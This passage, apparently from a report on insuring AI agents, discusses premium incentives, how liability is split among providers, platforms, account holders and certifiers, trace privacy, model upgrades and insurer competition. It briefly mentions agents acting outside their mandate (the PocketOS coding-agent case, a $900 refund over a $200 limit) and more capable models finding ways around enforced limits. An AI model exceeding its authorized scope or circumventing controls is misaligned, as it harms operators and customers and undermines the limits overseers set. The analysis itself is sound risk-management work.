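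Whether the threat of recovery encourages honesty depends on how much the retailer could repay. Suppose the premium depends on the permissions the retailer declares, and the retailer saves $10,000 a year by describing loose credentials as tight. It has a 3 percent chance each year of causing $1 million in customers' claims. If the insurer could always recover the full amount, the lie would cost the retailer an average of $30,000 a year. The threat therefore works if the insurer expects to recover more than a third of the claims.

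A retailer with only $200,000 has much less to lose. Even if recovery were certain, it would cost this retailer at most $6,000 a year on average, which is less than the $10,000 it would save by lying. Inspections with smaller penalties might work better. Chen shows that a penalty must at least equal the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection to deter a false report. If inspections caught 30 percent of false declarations each year, a penalty of about $33,300 would cancel the $10,000 saving, and this retailer could afford to pay it.

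The insurer might also recover from somebody else. Zhang and Xu (2026) ask in *Delegation Rights* who should control an AI agent that works inside its user's account on another company's platform. They would protect the agent's access if the agent meets verifiable standards, including authorization that is explicit, specific to a task and easy to revoke. For example, permission to compare products would not include permission to buy one.

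Their proposal divides responsibility among four parties:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acts outside the agent's scope, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance |
| Platform | Unfairly excluding certified agents, and negligent security |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, and failing to update standards |

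In the PocketOS case, this would probably put most of the responsibility on the coding agent's supplier, and perhaps some on Railway, the cloud host. PocketOS held the account, but it didn't deliberately misuse the agent or ignore a warning.

If the retailer had bought its refund agent from a vendor, this rule would give it a reason to write a narrow, clear mandate, because the vendor would answer for anything the agent did outside it. But the retailer could write a $200 limit, give the agent a login with no refund limit, and blame the vendor for a $900 refund. A sensible vendor would insist on enforcing the limit in the payment system before accepting the risk.

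Zhang and Xu base this division on the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent or control the risk. Their economic model doesn't prove that the division is best. By that principle, a retailer that chose the unlimited login should share the cost. Zhang and Xu also suggest requiring high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help when a provider is too small to pay.

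### Small operators, privacy, new models and competition

Inspecting an agent's permissions costs money, and a $500 premium can't cover a custom audit. A small shop might instead buy an agent with fixed settings that an insurer has already checked, or let the vendor report the agent's permissions automatically. Making policyholders pay a share of each loss is cheap to administer but harder on small firms. A retailer worth $200,000 would lose everything if it had to pay 20% of a $1 million loss. Capping its share would help but would weaken its incentive to be careful.

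Traces raise privacy problems because they can contain customers' complaints, addresses and orders. *Insuring Every Action* separates the detailed debugging record, which the company can redact, from the permanent claims log. The claims log stores digital fingerprints of requests with the prices and decisions. This lets the insurer check a record without routinely reading every message, though a list of permissions would reveal even less about customers.

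Neither pricing system described here charges for reading data. Xu and colleagues assign a high irreversibility score to sending a message, so their system could price a leak once the agent sends one. *Insuring Every Action* tracks reading separately but leaves its price to future work. An insurer that used either system unchanged might undercharge for an agent that can read every customer's file.

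Past traces also become less useful when the operator changes models. Xu and colleagues propose that major upgrades trigger a new review or a revised premium. Enforced limits should stay useful for longer. In Chen's database tests, three older models caused average losses between $988 and $1,226 without controls. With a small enough budget, the pricing software prevented losses from all three. An insurer should still recheck the limits after an upgrade, because a more capable model may find new ways around them.

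A fault shared by many operators' agents would be harder to handle. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. One faulty update could therefore lead to claims from thousands of operators with accurate mandates.

If inspections are cheap enough, insurers that inspect permissions could attract careful retailers by charging them less than insurers that charge everyone the average price. Xu and colleagues simulate a similar market, in which low-risk customers leave the insurer that charges everyone the same price, and its premium rises toward the cost of covering its riskiest customers.

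Strict claims terms are easier for competitors to undercut. A rival could promise never to recover payments from its customers, or could cover the 20 percent share meant to keep them careful. Those offers would especially attract careless operators, so the rival might eventually lose money on them, but perhaps only after several years of profitable sales.

Insurers could limit this by agreeing on common standards, as they did when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to develop standard application forms for AI risks. They also suggest that regulators or Lloyd's set a date to end silent coverage. Without one, many operators may prefer to keep an old policy that never mentions AI, because it may cover some of the same losses without the insurer asking what their agents can do.
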